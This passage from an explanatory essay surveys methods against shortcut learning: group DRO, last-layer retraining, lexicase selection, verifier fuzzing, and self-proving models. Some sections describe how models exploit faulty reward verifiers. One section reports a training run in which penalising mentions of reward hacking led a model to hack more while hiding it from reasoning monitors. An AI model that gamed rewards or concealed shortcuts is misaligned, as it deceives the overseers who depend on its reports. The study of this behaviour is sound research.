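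Results on tasks with a known rule were mixed. Changing the training distribution helped Charton's GCD networks a great deal but mostly failed on Collatz steps. Balancing the number of rules in logic problems did not remove most of BERT's errors.

Counterfactual examples come in pairs that differ only in what should change the answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews with as few edits as possible. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and those trained on the edited reviews did badly on the originals. Training on both kinds mostly fixed the problem. But Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that edited examples from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, didn't help models generalise better than the same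 number of unedited ones.

One possible reason is that writers make only a few kinds of edit. The pairs break the old cue, but if writers mostly reverse a review by changing "brilliant" to "dull", a classifier can learn to look for such adjectives and ignore everything the writers left unchanged, such as a remark about walking out halfway.

Adversarial filtering doesn't require anyone to name the cue. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes a method that trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, then discards the examples they most often classify correctly when those examples are left out of training. After filtering, a strong language model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62%. Filtering makes SNLI a harder test, but the drop doesn't show that a model trained on the remaining examples learns the intended rule. The filter also can't distinguish examples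 that are easy because of a writing habit from examples that are easy because the inference is simple.

The main objection to all three methods is that removing one cue leaves others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that selecting examples that fool strong models didn't remove the cues in ANLI's hypotheses. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) tested the objection directly with pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car. Several methods that reduced a network's reliance on one of these cues increased its reliance on the other. Gradient starvation would explain this, because when the easiest cue stops predicting the label, the network makes errors that it can reduce by learning the next easiest cue.

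### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a small group of cases. Let p_g be the share of cases in group g, and L_g the average loss in that group. Ordinary training minimises the first of these quantities, and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the second:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g L_g, \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_g L_g.$$

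Suppose that 95% of cases belong to one group, on which a model is 99% accurate, and that it is 40% accurate on the other 5%. Its average accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.40 \approx 0.96.$$

A second model is 96% accurate on the large group and 80% accurate on the small one. Its average is 95.2%, so a developer who looks only at the average will prefer the first model, although the second is twice as accurate on the small group. In the average, one point of accuracy on the large group is worth 19 points on the small one. (Training uses the loss instead of accuracy, but the weights are the same.)

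Sagawa and colleagues compared the two objectives on Waterbirds, CelebA (predicting celebrities' hair colour), and MNLI. They treated each combination of label and suspected cue as a group. The cue was the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA, and negation words such as "never" in MNLI. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples.

| Collection and length of training | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
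|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, full | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, full | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, stopped early | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MNLI, full | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MNLI, stopped early | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

After full training, group DRO made little or no difference on CelebA and MNLI. By then the networks fitted nearly every training example, including the rare ones, so the loss was close to zero in every group. The average loss and the highest group loss were both near their minimum, so changing the objective gave the network nothing more to learn. Sagawa and colleagues describe the results on all three datasets this way, although the worst group on Waterbirds gained 17 points.

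Stopping early prevents the network from memorising every training example, so it still gets some of them wrong. Under ordinary training, the error rate is then much higher in the rare group. On Waterbirds, the network got only 7.1% of that group's training examples right. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly across groups. A much stronger penalty on large connection strengths had a similar effect on the two image collections, where group DRO with this penalty got 84.6% and 86.7% of the worst group right. The penalty didn't help on MNLI.

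Sagawa and colleagues report a loss of 1 to 3 points in average accuracy when training is stopped early for both networks being compared. On Waterbirds, average accuracy falls a little more, from 97.3% to 93.2%, if the developer would otherwise have trained to the end. This is a very good trade for a user who sees water birds on land as often as on water.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to suspect the shortcut beforehand. The groups in MNLI are based on negation words, so the objective does not directly discourage the word-overlap rule that HANS tests. Group labels may be less necessary when developers can tune the training. Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty against gradient starvation does not use group labels in its formula, and it came within about five points of group DRO's accuracy on the worst group in CelebA.

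### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier usually computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, kept the earlier layers, and fitted a new last layer on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose from about 75% to 93% on Waterbirds and from about 47% to 88% on CelebA.

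The earlier layers must therefore have extracted usable features of the birds and the hair, even though the original networks gave too much weight to the background or to gender. A last layer can ignore a feature that the earlier layers still compute, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Shah and colleagues' experiments, where shuffling the complex features had no effect on the networks' accuracy. The bird and hair networks had first been trained on a large general collection of photographs, which is probably where many of the features came from. A network trained from scratch on Waterbirds might have no good bird features to reweight.

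This method takes little compute because it adjusts only a small part of the network. It still needs group labels for the balanced set, and it can't help with a cue that nobody thought to balance.

### When ordinary training is hard to beat

Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary networks classified about 75% of the worst group correctly on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues' classified 60% correctly. Much of a new method's apparent gain can therefore come from comparing it with a less carefully tuned ordinary network.

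Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced the benchmark DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It has seven collections of pictures, each drawn from several sources, such as photographs and sketches, and methods are tested on a source that was absent from training. They compared 14 methods, including group DRO, using the same network and amount of tuning for each. On average, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, because using examples from the test source to choose them gives the method information it shouldn't have.

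*Change Is Hard* (2023) presents SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 methods on 12 collections of images, text and medical data. The methods improved accuracy on the worst subgroup when a cue was correlated with the label or when some labels were rare. They did not reliably help when a subgroup was rare for other reasons or missing from the training data.

These results don't contradict the trials of group DRO and last-layer retraining. The Waterbirds training set includes water birds on land, labeled as a group, and the test measures accuracy on that same group. DomainBed gives methods the source of each training picture, but no examples from the new source and no indication of which cues will fail there. There is good evidence that developers can reduce reliance on a known shortcut if they have some examples where it gives the wrong answer, but the evidence is much weaker for shortcuts that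 nobody has identified.

### Selecting programs one test at a time

Lexicase selection is another way to avoid averaging. It is used in genetic programming, which improves a population of programs by repeatedly copying and altering the better ones. Many systems choose which programs to copy by their total score. Lexicase selection instead goes through the test cases in a new random order for each choice. It keeps only the programs that do best on the first case, then of those, the ones that do best on the second, and so on until one program is left or the cases run out.

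The table shows three programs and four tests, where 1 is a pass.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Choosing by average score always favours A, and B is the least likely to survive. Lexicase selection picks B whenever test 4 comes first, which happens a quarter of the time. It picks A in all other orders, because C passes nothing that A fails. The population therefore keeps the only program that passes test 4, and later programs may combine its code with A's. Choosing by the worst single test would not work here, because every program fails at least one test, so all three would tie.

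*Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, Spector and Matheson, 2015) found that lexicase selection solved problems such as designing digital multipliers more often than selection by total error. Lexicase selection would also drop a program that prints "yes" for every input at the first test where the right answer is "no" and another remaining program gets it right.

Lexicase selection needs no group labels because it treats every test as its own group. But it can't preserve an ability that no test requires, and it may keep programs that pass a rare test by a trick. Applying it to language models would take more than a new reward formula, because RLVR usually adjusts one model instead of choosing among a population of programs.

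### Checking the verifier before training

For models trained with rewards, a developer can fix the verifier. Checking rules against renamed trains removed the incentive to list trains by name, but stronger program tests made little difference in Zhang's small experiment. The researchers measured both effects by training models, whereas *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes looking for the verifier's errors before training starts.

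The method, fuzzing, feeds a program large numbers of deliberately odd inputs. Here the inputs are model outputs that are wrong in some known way, such as a solution that mentions the right number but ends with a different one. The verifier under test and a stricter one both check each output. Outputs that only the first verifier accepts point to errors in it that a model could learn to exploit during training.

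Ray wrote faulty verifiers for three kinds of task and then repaired them one step at a time. The share of wrong outputs they accepted changed as follows:

- For arithmetic answers, the first verifier accepted an output if the first number in it was right, and let through 83.3% of wrong outputs. Requiring a marked final answer lowered this to 23.3%. Rejecting contradictory final answers made no further difference, and a tighter limit on numerical error brought it to 0%.
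- For tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software), checking only that the required fields were present let through 87.4%. Checking the name of the tool lowered this to 74.8%, and checking the values in the fields to 37.4%. Three stricter rules about the format removed the rest.
- For programs, a verifier that accepted printed text as a correct result let through 55%. Requiring the function to return the right value lowered this to 26%, and adding hidden tests brought it to 0%.

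Ray put the errors into the verifiers and chose outputs that would trigger them, so these figures don't estimate how often verifiers are wrong in practice. The strict verifiers scored 0% partly because their checks match the kinds of wrong output the fuzzer produces.

The test of existing software is more informative. A widely used checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All ten stated the right value in passing without marking it as the final answer, so whether they are false positives depends on what the task requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60. Ray presents this as a trade-off, because the stricter checker could read fewer formats and accepted only 40 of all 100 outputs, compared with 50 for math-verify. But both checkers accepted all 40 correct outputs, so they disagreed only on those ten. The stricter checker might reject some correct answers if the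 test included a wider range of them.

Ray imitated training with a simple search that kept and altered the answer templates that earned the most reward. When the faulty arithmetic verifier set the reward, the average reached 0.967, but only 15.4% of the answers passed the strict verifier. When the strict verifier set the reward, the average was 0.762 and 76.2% of the answers passed. The search used no language model and drew on a fixed pool of templates with many exploits, so it shows that the verifier's errors can be exploited but not how soon a model would find them.

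Fuzzing works well for finding repeatable errors like the one in the train puzzles, because a simple template can trigger them every time. Zhang's check complements fuzzing by looking for false positives among an untrained model's own programs, which finds the errors that the model already makes.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Penalising shortcuts can make them harder to see if the penalty depends on what a model writes about them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put this kind of pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

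During the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed this increase and concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

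If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number that it did mention would have fallen by only about 10%, from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall would then have to come from fewer mentions per shortcut or fewer mentions in honest solutions. This calculation is rough because the features of a solution are only a sign of a shortcut.

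In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Whether the penalty also made shortcuts more common is less clear, since training can increase shortcuts that earn reward even without a penalty.

Group DRO avoids this problem because its loss depends only on the network's predictions. Changing how the network represents a picture of a water bird in front of land doesn't lower the loss unless the prediction also changes.

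### Models that prove their answers

All the methods so far aim to change what a model learns, and developers then have to measure success on more test questions. A proof of each answer lets people trust a single output without knowing how the model produced it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls a model self-proving if it can convince a fixed verifier that its answers are right.

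The verifier is an ordinary program that people write for one task, and it must have two properties. Completeness means that every right answer has a proof that the verifier accepts. Soundness means that for every input x and every wrong answer y,

$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts } y \text{ for } x] \le s,$$

where s is a small number, whatever the model sends as a proof. Soundness applies to every single input, unlike the bound for random tests, which limits only the share of inputs that go wrong. The model's own success rate, which Amit and colleagues call verifiability, is still an average over random inputs.

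Their main example is the greatest common divisor. To prove that the GCD of two numbers x₀ and x₁ is y, the model supplies two whole numbers z₀ and z₁, which may be negative. The verifier checks that

$$z_0x_0 + z_1x_1 = y$$

and that y divides both x₀ and x₁. The second check shows that y is a common divisor. Any other common divisor also divides z₀x₀ + z₁x₁, which is y, so none can be larger than y. For this verifier, s is 0.

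For example, the GCD of 212 and 159 is 53, and the proof is z₀ = 1 and z₁ = −1, because 212 − 159 = 53. A claim that the GCD is 51 fails because 51 doesn't divide 212. Charton's base-10 network would have output 1, since 53 is not a product of 2s and 5s. Although 1 divides both inputs, no proof exists for it, because 212z₀ + 159z₁ is always a multiple of 53. The verifier would therefore reject this answer, even though the shortcut that produced it works on most random pairs.

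Amit and colleagues trained small transformers on numbers up to 10,000, with small numbers as common as in Charton's improved training data, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. They used three kinds of training:

- In transcript learning, the training examples include a valid proof after each answer.
- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training strengthens those that the verifier accepts.
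- In annotated transcript learning, the examples also show the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, extended to find z₀ and z₁.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training with verifier feedback took over a month on one graphics processor, whereas training with annotations took about 75 minutes. The models trained with annotations learned more than how to copy the steps. A model that could carry out only the number of steps shown in training would fail on every pair that needs more, and all the models proved more answers than such a model could.

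The model trained on answers alone is right more often, but its user can't tell which 0.2% of the answers are wrong. With the annotated model, the user knows which 96.0% of the answers are right and has to get the remaining 4.0% another way. Those failures may still be concentrated in rare kinds of pair, as the GCD networks' errors were, but they appear as rejected proofs instead of wrong answers.

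The proof doesn't show that the model follows Euclid's algorithm. Models that read numbers in a base with more prime factors proved a few percentage points more of their answers, so the networks may still be using divisibility cues. The guarantee would be the same if the model had guessed all three numbers, whereas self-correction works only if the program is right on most random inputs.

Amit and colleagues consider RLVR a form of their verifier feedback. The crucial difference is the verifier, since a wrong Python function can pass three tests but a wrong divisor can't pass the GCD check. With a sound verifier, any answer that earns the reward is right, or very probably right if s is above 0.

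A model can still learn shortcuts for finding proofs when a sound verifier checks them. When proofs are hard to find, developers sometimes create the proof first and build a problem to match. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such problems may learn patterns in how they were built, much as a program can exploit the way a tester planted solutions in 3-SAT formulas. Such a model would fail to prove its answers to problems from other sources, but the verifier would still reject its wrong answers.

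### How strong a check is

Some other calculations have quick and reliable checks. To check whether a table of numbers C is the matrix product of A and B, a user can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If one entry of C is wrong, the two results differ whenever r has a 1 in the matching position, which is half the time. Whatever the pattern of errors, a wrong C passes at most half the time, so ten independent repetitions miss it less than once in 1,000 times. For large matrices, these checks take far less work than multiplying A and B by the usual method.

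Other checks have a known chance of catching an error, but that chance is too small to help much. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule has to satisfy J requirements, checking one at random exposes a faulty schedule with probability at least 1/J. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser would have to check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. The matrix check does better because its calculation allows half of all possible checks to detect a single wrong entry.

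Human reviewers also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Their guarantees for a human reviewer hold only if both kinds of error are limited, and whoever applies the method has to justify those limits for the task.

### Machine-checked proofs and the statements they prove

Computer-checked mathematics works on the same principle as the GCD example. Amit and colleagues treat models that write proofs in Lean and similar languages as self-proving models for particular proof systems. A proof that passes the check is valid whether the model found it by insight, by imitating other proofs or by trying millions of combinations.

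However, a formal proof establishes only the formal statement, which Zhang and colleagues note may not match the informal claim. Suppose someone specifies the GCD task by requiring that the answer divide both numbers, but forgets to require that it be the greatest such number. The answer 1 then has a valid proof for every pair, so a perfect checker would always accept it, even though 1 is the GCD of only 61% of random pairs. People therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

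A proof can also establish something true that isn't what the user needs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes proofs about a model's average score. An auditor draws a random sample of inputs, the model's owner reports the result on each one, and the auditor repeats a few of the evaluations. Detecting an error of size g in the claimed average takes a sample of about 1/g² inputs, but the auditor has to evaluate only about 1/g of them. For an error of one percentage point, the auditor runs roughly 100 evaluations instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

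This makes audits cheaper and prevents the owner from inflating the score. But the proof covers only average accuracy over all inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that any single answer is right or that the model is accurate on any one group. A model that is 99% accurate on a large group and 40% accurate on a small one could get a valid certificate for its 96% average.

### Tasks without a sound check

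For many tasks, nobody can write a sound verifier. No formal statement defines a photograph of a cow, and a chest X-ray contains no short proof that the patient has pneumonia. In programming, a developer can prove that a sorting program returns the same items in sorted order, but a request to make a website easier to use is too imprecise for such a proof.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study programming tasks that are impractical to specify formally because they depend partly on plain language and background knowledge. They replace a fixed verifier with a trusted but weaker neural network, which questions a stronger model about its code and learns from labelled examples when to accept the code.

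A learned verifier has the same problem as random tests. It can have a low average error and still accept certain kinds of wrong code, and training a model to get its code accepted rewards it for producing those kinds. For safety-critical systems, Hammond and Adam-Day would therefore prefer to minimise the verifier's error on the worst input rather than its average error. In training, though, they can measure the worst case only among the labelled examples, so the verifier could still accept wrong code that is unlike any of them.
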